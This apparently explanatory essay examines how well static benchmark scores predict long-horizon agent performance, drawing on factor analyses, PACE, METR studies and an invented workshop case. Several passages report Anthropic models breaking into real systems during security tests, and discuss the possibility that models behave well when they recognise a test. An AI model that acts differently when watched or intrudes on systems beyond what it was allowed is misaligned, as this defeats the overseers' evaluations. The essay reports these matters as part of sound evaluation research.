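| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
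| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small are nearly tied on the static tests but 70 points apart on the games. Differences in the harness may explain some of this gap. The adapter added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's best score, but a harness effect of that size would explain only about half of the gap. Two models with similar static scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they learn an unfamiliar environment, even when both tests use the same kind of coloured grids.

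The first ARC-AGI-3 scores were also misleading to anyone who treated them as a lasting limit, because GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% within six months. The scores correctly showed that the models of March 2026 could hardly play the games in the official harness, but not whether the obstacle was the models' ability to learn or the harness's memory, or how long it would last.

A model that scores 92% on a science test could be like Sonnet 5.5 or like Inkling 2 Small. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 would help tell them apart, but it would be far from showing that the model can learn a new job. The benchmark's games don't change while the player thinks, their controls are simple, and a person can finish most of them in minutes. In a real project, an agent may have to wait months to find out whether it has understood the rules.

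## Whether static scores predict long-horizon performance after all

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small nearly tie on static puzzles and finish 70 points apart on unfamiliar games, but they are an unusual pair. Most models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others, including many tests of agent work. If this pattern holds, one score may be evidence of far more than the skills its questions directly test.

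A test doesn't have to resemble what it predicts. A customer could rely on a science quiz, much like Cronbach and Meehl's employer with the block test, if models with high science scores were reliably good agents. The quiz would also be cheap. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all of SWE-bench Verified costs about $600, while a GPQA question costs about a cent.

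### How one number can summarise many tests

In this invented table, five models take two quizzes and one agent test.

| Model | Science quiz | Maths quiz | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| C | 65 | 60 | 35 |
| D | 75 | 80 | 40 |
| The company's old model | 85 | 85 | 60 |

Scores on the science quiz and the agent test have a correlation of 0.98. A straight line fitted to the data predicts every agent score from the science score to within about five points.

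A general factor expresses this pattern as one number for each model. If we measure scores in standard deviations from the average, the score of model m on test b is

score(m, b) = a_b × g_m + remainder

Here g_m is the model's general factor and a_b is how strongly the test depends on it. When the remainders are small, one g value per model is enough to reproduce nearly the whole table. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variation between models, called the first component. In the invented table, it captures about 98% of the variation. If K tests all correlate r with each other, the first component's share is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K, so twelve tests with correlations of 0.79 would give 81%.

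Real benchmarks come close to this. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used scores that Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026 for twelve benchmarks. Four are "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many tool calls. Complete scores existed for 96 setups from 89 models. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component captured 79.4% of the variance. An older study by Ilić and Gignac, which Zhu cites, found an average correlation of 0.73 among twelve tests across 591 models.

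Human test scores are less uniform. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in human cognitive test scores. Psychologists still dispute whether this component comes from a single capacity or from many smaller skills that the tests share. The same uncertainty applies to models, but a forecaster doesn't need to resolve it.

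### Forecasts of agent scores

Zhu tested how well a single number predicts economic benchmark scores by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and using the other eleven benchmarks to predict its scores. The plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. That is a strong result, but the eleven always included the other three economic benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well static tests alone would predict the hidden scores.

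Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, come closer to long tasks. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests, so they gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, in which a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They then compared the capability values with METR's time horizons, fitting a line on about 60% of the models that had both measures and testing it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon.

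GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accounted for 75% on its own. But results varied widely by benchmark. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models.

Their formula for the horizon in minutes is e^(3.69C − 4.58). For three models whose horizons METR had estimated, it gives:

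| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

The formula ranks the models correctly and gets their horizons roughly right. It is much less accurate about the gains from one model to the next. It predicts that GPT-5's horizon would be 73 minutes longer than o3's, but METR's estimates for the two models differ by 27 minutes.

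PACE is the most direct attempt to replace agent tests with static ones. Song and colleagues collected 14 models' results on 19 static benchmarks and four agent benchmarks: GAIA, which requires research on the web; SWE-bench Verified; a version of SWE-bench with images; and SWT-bench, where agents write tests that expose a software fault. Using 13 of the models, they chose 100 static items on which success correlated with high agent scores, and built a formula from those items to predict the remaining model's agent scores. They repeated this with each model left out in turn.

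| Agent benchmark | Average error, in points | Correlation between predicted and actual scores |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.78 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.61 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.80 |
| SWT-bench | 5.1 | 0.78 |

The average error was 3.8 points. Song and colleagues also used the items to pick the better agent from two models, and they were right 84% of the time. With only 25 items, the average error was 4.0 points.

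PACE's average error of 2.1 points on SWE-bench Verified is less impressive than it looks. A standard statistical method that Song and colleagues tried for comparison had an average error of 2.8 points there, although its predictions correlated only 0.16 with the actual scores. Such weakly correlated predictions can have so small an error only if the models' scores are close together. PACE still had a smaller error, and its correlations on the other three benchmarks show that it extracted information from static items.

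This evidence shows that static scores can predict how well agents do tasks that take a person minutes or hours, but none of it involves a year of simulated business or a project lasting months.

### Where static scores predict badly

Qin and colleagues found that six models with nearly equal MMLU scores were up to 30 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. They also compared five general benchmarks of knowledge, code and mathematics with four agent benchmarks, using scores for up to twelve models, and most of the correlations were negative. For instance, GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored above 92, yet GLM-4.5 ranked alongside them on SWE-bench Verified.

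The same researchers then built static questions that did predict agent scores. They made each question from a single step in a record of successful agent work. One type shows the first part of a software repair and asks which plan should come next, with plans from later in the same repair as the wrong options. Models' scores on these questions correlated strongly with their scores on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on a second set, built from records of web research, also correlated strongly with SWE-bench Verified, and that correlation is harder to explain by shared subject matter. MMLU was therefore a poor predictor in their data because its questions didn't draw on the skills that separated the agents, not because it was static.

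Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* that long-document tests differ in kind from long agent tasks, even though an agent's history can also run to 100,000 tokens. Most long-document tests consist of one question about a fixed text, while an agent's history mixes documents with tool results and the agent's own earlier decisions. An agent must also write long plans and commands, whereas a document test usually needs only a short answer.

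Their results on General AgentBench allow a rough check of this argument. The benchmark includes MathHay, which requires models to find facts in long, noisy documents and calculate with them, and which comes with no tools of its own. Across ten models, the correlation of MathHay scores is −0.18 with SWE-bench Verified, 0.10 with the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench and 0.25 with BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest MathHay score and the second-highest score on SWE-bench Verified. Ten models are too few for precise correlations, and all three are compatible with a true value of 0.5, but none is close to the 0.79 that Zhu found.

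Krakauer reports that the general factor is weakening. The analysis groups models into four periods and uses four static tests: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

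Krakauer links the fall to the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, which gained more in mathematics than in recall. That is plausible, but the last row includes only four models. Random numbers for four models on four tests would typically give a first component of about 60%, so we can conclude almost nothing from a share of 64%. When Krakauer analysed the models from all periods together, the first component still accounted for 93%.

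The paper also removes the general factor from five tests and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24. The five tests depend on the factor about equally, so what is left after removing it must add up to roughly zero for each model. With five tests, this forces an average correlation of about −0.25, so the negative average doesn't support Krakauer's reading of it as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. The positive correlations that remain, 0.59 between the two hardest reasoning tests and 0.53 between school mathematics and coding, are more interesting.

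Zhu provides better evidence that a single average omits useful information. Describing each model by three factors instead of one average raised the explained variance in the hidden economic scores from 77% to 81%. The improvement was statistically clear overall and for three of the four economic benchmarks. It appeared with linear formulas, which fitted best, but the single average did better with methods based on decision trees.

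Three factors also improved the predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The economic benchmarks therefore didn't show up as a separate ability, and they failed the test of discriminant validity that Zhu had set in advance. The result suggests that models have many kinds of strengths and weaknesses that an average hides. Ho and colleagues found, for example, that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, while Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

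### Ranking many models and reading one gain

Suppose we add the company's new model to the invented table. Its science score has risen to 92, but it still scores 85 on maths and 60 on the agent test. Adding it slightly raises the correlation between the science quiz and the agent test, from 0.981 to 0.985. So scores on the two tests can be highly correlated across models even when one model has improved only on the quiz.

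The correlation comes mostly from large differences, such as the 45 points of science between model A and the old model. The company's claim depends on a difference of seven points. Zhu's figures show how much harder small differences are to read. The average of eleven benchmarks missed a hidden score by about 0.47 standard deviations of the spread between models. If the errors for two models are independent, the error in the difference between them is about 0.67. The chance that the model with the higher forecast is really better then depends on the size of its predicted lead:

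| Predicted lead, in standard deviations | Chance that the lead is real |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 62% |

Two versions of one model probably share some of their forecast error, so a small gain would be easier to interpret than this suggests. But the forecast uses eleven benchmarks, and a single science score would usually predict less accurately.

Changing the test conditions can also alter the gaps between models' scores while leaving much of the ranking intact. Most agent tests supply only the tools a task needs. Li and colleagues gave agents the tools for search, coding and customer service all at once, and average scores fell by 7% to 31%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed first and second, but GPT-5's lead shrank from 12.5 points to 2.1.

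**Scores near the top.** Correlations fall when all the models in a comparison are similar. If two tests correlate r across all models, and we keep only models whose scores on the first test have a fraction k of the original spread, the correlation becomes

rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

If static and long-horizon scores have a correlation of 0.8 across a full set of models, the correlation falls to 0.32 among models with a quarter of the spread in static scores, even though the relation between the tests hasn't changed. If the true correlation is 0.32, the correlation measured in a sample of six models would be negative more than a quarter of the time. Random error in the scores lowers the correlation further.

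This explains much of the conflict between Zhu's results and those of Qin and colleagues. Zhu's models ranged from weak to strong. In Qin and colleagues' study, most models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, but from around 20 to over 60 on SWE-bench Verified. The negative correlations in that study show what a customer faces when choosing among the leading models, whose scores on tests like GPQA Diamond are now also bunched near the top. These correlations aren't evidence that learning more makes a model a worse agent.

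Newer models tend to be better at most things, so two abilities with no direct connection would still correlate across models from different years, like shoe size and vocabulary in children, which both increase with age. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Release date and model size alone predicted 46% of the variance in the hidden economic scores.

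To remove this effect, Zhu subtracted the part of each score that the model's release date predicted and analysed the remainder. The leading factor's share of the variation the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was so large that the true change could be zero or more than twice as big. Krakauer's similar correction reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%. In a 2026 thesis that Zhu describes, Ryan Kearns corrected for model size on an older leaderboard, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

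Models that do unusually well for their release date on one test tend to do so on others, so release date alone does not explain the general factor. Correcting for date may also remove too much, because newer models are better trained, and some of that training improves several abilities at once.

The company can fairly argue that its new model is probably a better agent than the old one, because newer models usually have been. But this argument rests on release date and would be almost as strong if nobody had run the science test. The seven-point gain adds only the information that release date can't provide, which is much less than a correlation of 0.79 suggests.

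### Predicting a score without measuring the ability

PACE's choice of items shows that a test item can help predict a benchmark score without measuring the same ability. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair code, and the tasks consist only of text. Yet of the 100 static items that Song and colleagues selected to predict it, 34 came from VisualWebBench, which tests the understanding of web pages as images, and 29 came from VisualPuzzles. Only 7 came from PlanBench. Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models could already do the ordinary coding items, so those items no longer separated the models, while the picture items still did.

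Picture-puzzle scores probably predict coding scores because the companies that trained models well enough to solve the puzzles also trained them well for coding. The puzzles don't measure the ability to repair software. If a developer removed a model's ability to read images, the forecast of its coding score would fall sharply, but the model would probably repair text-based code as well as before. If the developer instead trained the model on thousands of picture puzzles, the forecast would rise with no improvement in coding. A measure of coding ability shouldn't change in either case.

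The pool is also large enough for some items to look predictive by chance. The 19 static benchmarks contain about 59,700 items, and Song and colleagues used known agent scores to choose among them. An item that the seven best of 13 agents get right and the other six get wrong looks like an excellent predictor. But if every answer were a coin toss, each item would have a 1 in 8,192 chance of showing that pattern, so about seven items in the pool would show it by luck. The standard method mentioned earlier had this problem. It reproduced the SWE-bench Verified scores of all 14 models almost perfectly when it was given those scores, but failed on models whose scores it was not given.

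Song and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the items again each time they set a model aside, so lucky items had no advantage in predicting that model. But the 14 models include close relatives, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, or Kimi K2 and K2.5. When one was set aside, its relative usually remained among the other 13, which made the prediction easier than it would be for a new type of model. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for new types of model and recommend recalibrating the method regularly.

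Nobody chose the 200 questions in the company's science test for how well they predict agent scores, so we can't assume the test is as accurate as PACE. PACE shows that 100 well-chosen items can predict some agent scores, but it doesn't show that every static score does.

The items in PACE are a little more encouraging for planning. PlanBench supplied 37 of the 100 items for GAIA and 56 for SWT-bench. Written planning problems may require some of the same skills as those tasks, or they may only have happened to separate these 14 models, as the pictures did for SWE-bench Verified. Training a model on planning problems alone and then running it as an agent would help distinguish the two explanations.

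### The sceptical position

*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) concludes that benchmark scores should not be used as a reliable indicator of language models' general cognitive capabilities. Its main arguments are that developers train towards the tests, that few benchmark designers have shown that their tests matter outside the test, and that closer examination shows the models don't understand the problems they solve.

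The first argument applies Goodhart's law, which Fodor quotes as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People who practise for an IQ test get higher marks, but those marks are then worse at predicting how they perform on other tasks. Fodor expects the problem to be worse for models, because developers can adapt a model's design and training data to a test far more thoroughly than a person can practise. Fodor cites a study in which training on the practice portions of question-answering and reading tests roughly doubled scores, and training for some benchmarks lowered scores on others.

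This could make any of the forecasts above wrong. If the company had trained the new model on 50,000 exam-style science questions, the old relation between science scores and agent scores would no longer apply to it, because that relation came from models with different training. The history of SWE-bench Verified supports Fodor, since leading models could reproduce some of its solutions from memory within about 18 months of its release.

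Fodor's second argument was largely right in February 2025 but has become weaker. Fodor objected that benchmark designers seldom present evidence that a high score goes with success on real-world tasks. Zhu, Ho and colleagues, and Song and colleagues, have since provided evidence that scores on one kind of test predict scores on quite different kinds. Just 100 static items can rank unseen models by their performance as agents with 84% accuracy, which would be unlikely if benchmark scores reflected only preparation for each test.

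But all three studies use benchmark scores to predict other benchmark scores or, for Ho and colleagues, time horizons on METR's tasks. Developers can train towards agent benchmarks too, and Zhu leaves open whether the scores predict professional work outside those benchmarks. The little evidence from actual work is less favourable. Naam's estimates from company records put agents' 80% time horizons well below what a general capability index implies.

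The third argument applies least well to newer models. Fodor cites findings that GPT-4's accuracy on physics questions fell from 65% to 26% when the questions were newly generated, and that irrelevant information made ChatGPT much worse at arithmetic. Fodor infers from such cases that language models learn superficial shortcuts and miss the structure of a problem. That was a reasonable conclusion about those models, but it doesn't fit Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved nearly as many planning tasks when random strings replaced the familiar names, or GPT-6 Astra, which worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person.

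Fodor also doubted that FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, would show real mathematical competence, because a model needs only the right number and might reach it by a complex shortcut. This is a sound criticism of the test, since a correct number doesn't show how the model found it. But it is a much weaker reason to doubt the models, because a shortcut that works on hundreds of new and varied problems begins to look like real competence.

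Someone can distrust a benchmark and still think the models that take it are capable. Fodor's criticisms of benchmarks have mostly held up, but several of the limits that the paper attributed to the models have not. A harder test of whether static scores predict agent scores would be to publish forecasts for a new model before anyone runs the agent tests, and to include models whose developers had trained heavily on the static items. Song and colleagues made predictions for models that already existed, so their results can't show how accurate their forecasts would be once developers had a reason to raise them.

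## How to combine several kinds of evidence

A customer can use static scores to forecast how a typical model will do at agent work. But someone about to give a project to one particular model needs to know how that model will do, and often has several results that disagree. Kane's method of breaking an argument into separate inferences can help with this too. The evaluator writes down each step from the results to the claim, then looks for evidence that could show the step is wrong.

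### Stating the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply this approach to AI and start from the claim rather than the test. They first ask whether the claim is about a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, or a construct, which an evaluator can't. For example, "answers the questions in this algebra textbook correctly" is a criterion, and "reasons mathematically" is a construct. They then ask whether the test measured the property the claim is about, and whether the argument from the test result to the claim relies on a construct.

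Salaudeen and colleagues think that solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons as well as a human expert, because human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability. A claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Even the claim about linear algebra needs checking, since olympiad problems require only school mathematics and a system could solve them without knowing any linear algebra.

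A test that can't support a broad claim may still support a smaller one, as the company's 92% does for similar science questions.

The claim that a model is "ready to run projects alone" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the model, the harness, the budget, the kind of projects, what counts as success and the required success rate, and it rules out human help.

### Looking for rival explanations

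METR's autumn 2026 study of Anthropic is a good example of testing a claim against rival claims. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing staff. METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, and suspected that AI was speeding up the company's research.

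METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as another possible cause of the faster progress. It could not rule out that Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, or that the gains applied only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR therefore limited its estimate of a doubled pace to well-specified tasks.

The company's claim is also only one possible explanation of the result. The model may have memorized similar problems, have knowledge of the subject but plan badly, or plan well but lose track of the plan. It may also have had one lucky run. The most useful next test is one where the company's claim and another explanation predict different results.

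### Questions, altered tasks and long runs

Unseen static questions are inexpensive to run and can rule out ignorance as the reason for a failure. Bean and colleagues recommend directly testing a model on any background knowledge that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure. If an agent knows how venue contracts work and still books the wrong venue, the evaluator can look for another cause. The questions stop being unseen once somebody publishes them or a developer trains on similar ones.

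Altered versions of known tasks help separate recall from skill, as the renamed Blocksworld puzzles did. But an alteration can make a task harder for everyone. Suppose a model scores 90% on the familiar version and 70% on the altered one, while people's scores fall by 15 points. Recall then probably explains little of the model's 20-point drop. The evaluator should therefore give both versions to people, or to a program that doesn't depend on the wording.

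In an interactive test, a model's earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later, but such tests also have more parts that can fail, including the simulation, the harness and the grader. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes automated evaluation as three layers whose errors compound. If each layer were sound 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be sound only 73% of the time.

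Repeated runs show whether a success was luck, provided that the evaluator counts successes in a way that fits the claim. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each run has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only an 8% chance of succeeding in all five. The first figure is the relevant one for a mathematician who needs one correct proof, but a customer with five projects needs all of them to succeed.

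*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency across repeated runs of simulated laboratory work. The chance that every run succeeded fell below 5% after four to six runs on two tasks, identifying the ions in a solution and working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. If the success rate was constant, it was about 47% to 61% per run.

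### Reading the steps

An agent can reach a right answer through bad work. To see how agents reached their answers, Ríos-García and colleagues collected more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two harnesses. A language model labelled the steps in each run, such as forming a hypothesis, testing it or changing a belief, and marked which steps depended on which.

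A pass/fail score would not have shown how the agents handled evidence. In 68% of the records, an agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. Agents revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26% of the records, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7%.

However, the 68% probably includes cases that were not mistakes. The rate was highest, at 82%, in fields where the agent only had to carry out a known procedure, and agents did some of their best work there. Many results in a routine procedure may need no response. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models in the study, also produced the labels, and all three models are now old. The study is better evidence that outcomes can hide poor reasoning than it is of how often current agents reason poorly.

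Dong and colleagues used records to find out why computer-use agents fail. They removed wrong verdicts and unclear cases from 150 recorded failures, then looked in each of the remaining 122 for the earliest mistake that doomed the run. An agent that clicks the same dead button ten times has a planning problem if it can't think of another approach, and a checking problem if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that the button does nothing. Planning and checking problems together outnumbered errors in carrying out an action, such as clicking in the wrong place. Training an agent to click more accurately would therefore have fixed only a minority of these failures.

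Reviewers can also miss records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests that a partner had accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to search for the relevant records, about 141,000 of them, but the search missed a set containing a fourth incident. Staff found that set while preparing files for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

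Automated review is the only practical way to read that many records, but someone has to check the reviewer. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic now advises developers to compare AI graders with human experts. An evaluator can also plant mistakes in some records and count how many the reviewer finds.

### Comparing with people and watching real work

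A score of 70% may be excellent or poor, depending on how people do on the same tasks. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with a human comparison. The comparison also depends on who the people are. ARC-AGI-3's baseline left out everyone who got stuck. For the company's claim, the right comparison is with people who run such projects for a living and have the same tools and information as the AI.

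The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, compares agents with paid freelancers. It consists of 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design, each with the brief and files that the freelancer received. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. At launch, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, although leading models already did very well on science questions. The 2.5% figure is too old to describe the agents of late 2026. The projects also involve no conversation with the client, so even a high score would not show that an agent can handle a client who changes the brief partway through.

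METR's trials with software developers came closer to ordinary work. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. Testimonials from satisfied users are therefore weak evidence, even when the users are experts.

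METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested a speedup instead. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these estimates unreliable because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the true savings were larger. The change between the trials shows how quickly a field result can go out of date. Both trials measured how much AI helps programmers, not whether it can work alone.

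### Four ways to combine the results

Suppose an evaluator tests three systems on five abilities that a project requires. The numbers are invented, and each is the percentage of test situations the system handled well.

| Ability | System P | System Q | System R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the subject | 98 | 72 | 95 |
| Planning | 85 | 70 | 90 |
| Carrying out steps | 90 | 68 | 60 |
| Recovering from errors | 82 | 66 | 58 |
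| Keeping records | 20 | 64 | 57 |
| **Average** | **75** | **68** | **72** |
| **Minimum** | **20** | **64** | **57** |

P has the highest average score but the lowest minimum. An average lets a strength make up for a weakness, which is reasonable if the abilities can replace one another, but in a project they often can't. For example, P's subject knowledge won't help if it loses track of which hotel it booked.

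The minimum avoids this problem and puts Q first, but it ignores every result except the weakest, and 64% on an easy test may reflect less ability than 57% on a hard one. It also falls as the evaluator adds tests. If a system's true score is 70% on every ability and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest of five scores will average about 64%, and the lowest of ten about 62%. A separate pass mark for each ability, with a margin for error, is usually better.

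If a project needs each of the five abilities exactly once and the results are independent, its chance of success is the product of the five success rates. R then ranks first at 17%, ahead of Q at 14% and P at 12%. Each of the three formulas therefore puts a different system first, and none of the systems suits a customer who needs reliable work.

A profile keeps the five scores separate. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, does this for ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of a total. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero for storing long-term memories. The paper warns that even a system with a total of 90% would be badly impaired if it had no such memory. The total alone would hide that weakness. But readers must still decide how to act on a profile, and its categories may not be separate abilities, as Desai and colleagues found with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

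In a written judgement, the evaluator explains how much weight each result deserves and why. An evaluator might choose P because the customer's database can keep the records for it, and then test P with the database attached, a solution that no formula would have produced. But two evaluators can reach different judgements from the same results, and a reader can't recompute either of them. The evaluator can reduce this problem by writing down before the tests which results would count against the claim.

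### Who has to prove what

The evidence someone needs depends on whether they claim that a system can do something reliably or that it can't do it at all.

A claim of reliability requires success on every necessary part, so one weak part refutes it. It also requires enough runs. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at a rate of at least r, an evaluator needs n successes in a row, where rⁿ is no more than 0.05.

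| Success rate to show | Successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |

A single success refutes a company's claim that its model can't do something dangerous, such as break into a power station's network, but each failure supports it only a little. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail 50 times in a row about 60% of the time. An attacker who could try 100 times with that model would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

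Failures also mean little unless the evaluator has seriously tried to draw the ability out, with a good harness, a large token budget, expert instructions and perhaps extra training. The evaluator also has to switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse, since a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the skill.

Evaluators can also measure how close a failing model is to success. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs. In machine-learning tasks, one or two steps were enough to raise performance above the usual level. When identifying ions and molecules, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution. If the task were dangerous, a model that needs a single hint would be much more worrying than one that needs nearly every step, even though both score zero without help.

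### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a claim of the second type. One section argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It presents the argument as eight numbered claims and then describes the argument's limitations.

One of the eight claims is that severe misalignment, present in nearly all situations but unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim. Experience with earlier models and tests of the current models' alignment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour and the training actually used each make it "somewhat unlikely". As with overlapping benchmarks, the four arguments together provide much weaker support if one flaw affects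 them all. For example, if models behave well whenever they recognise a test, test results could be misleading for both the current models and their predecessors. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR published an outside assessment of this section in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low in July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

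The difference in reasons matters more than the shared conclusion. If the risk is low because the models are well aligned, it may stay low as they improve, but if it is low because they can't yet cause a catastrophe, the argument weakens with every new model. By December, Anthropic had released stronger models than those in the report.

The agreement is only modest evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, so the report might have looked much the same if the risk had been higher. They also worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they could have inherited its errors. But that version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

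A second review had much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research too quickly. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both findings can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, but a single rating of "low risk" would have left out the second finding.

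Written judgements are most vulnerable when readers can't see the evidence behind them, as with METR's companion report on Anthropic's pace of development. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it considered the data proprietary. METR reduces the problem by stating when redactions matter to its conclusions, but outsiders still have to trust its reading of the data.

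### A month-long project, from claim to conclusion

In this invented case, a training firm wants the company's model to organise one-day workshops for up to 100 people, each of which takes four weeks to prepare. The firm first writes down its claim that the model can organise at least 90% of workshops successfully without help, when used in the product the firm would buy and limited to $500 of computing per workshop. A workshop counts as successful if it takes place on the agreed day, within budget and with every session staffed.

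The firm then collects its evidence, starting with the cheapest.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| 150 new questions on contracts, budgets and safety rules | 94% right |
| 60 familiar and 60 altered scheduling problems | Model: 88% and 80%. Professional organisers: 93% and 87% |
| 10 simulated workshops, four runs each | 34 of 40 runs successful (85%) |
| Professional organisers in the same simulation | 9 of 10 successful |
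| Review of the records of all 40 runs | 5 of the 34 successes depended on luck |
| 12 real workshops, with an observer who could step in | 9 needed no help (75%) |

Judging by the questions, lack of knowledge is an unlikely cause of failure. On the altered problems, the model scored 8 points lower and the organisers 6 points lower, so the firm sees little sign that the model relies on remembered schedules.

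The model came close to the 90% target and to the organisers' own success rate in the simulation, but it did worse in the real workshops. Chance could explain the difference, since a system with a true success rate of 90% would need help in at least 3 of 12 workshops about 11% of the time.

The records suggest a better explanation. Four of the ten simulated workshops included a late cancellation by a speaker or a venue. The model succeeded in all 24 runs without a cancellation and in 10 of the 16 with one. In 11 of those 16 runs, it noted the cancellation but left some later arrangement unchanged, such as a taxi to the old venue. Six of those 11 runs failed. In the other five, the simulated guests found their way anyway, which real guests might not do.

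If the model mishandles 11 in 16 late cancellations, 40% of real workshops have one and every mistake ruins the workshop, its success rate should be

1 − 0.40 × 11/16 = 72.5%

That is close to the 75% in the real workshops, where the observer stepped in three times, always after a late cancellation. Twelve workshops can't confirm the explanation, but it fits both sets of results and predicts where the next failures will occur.

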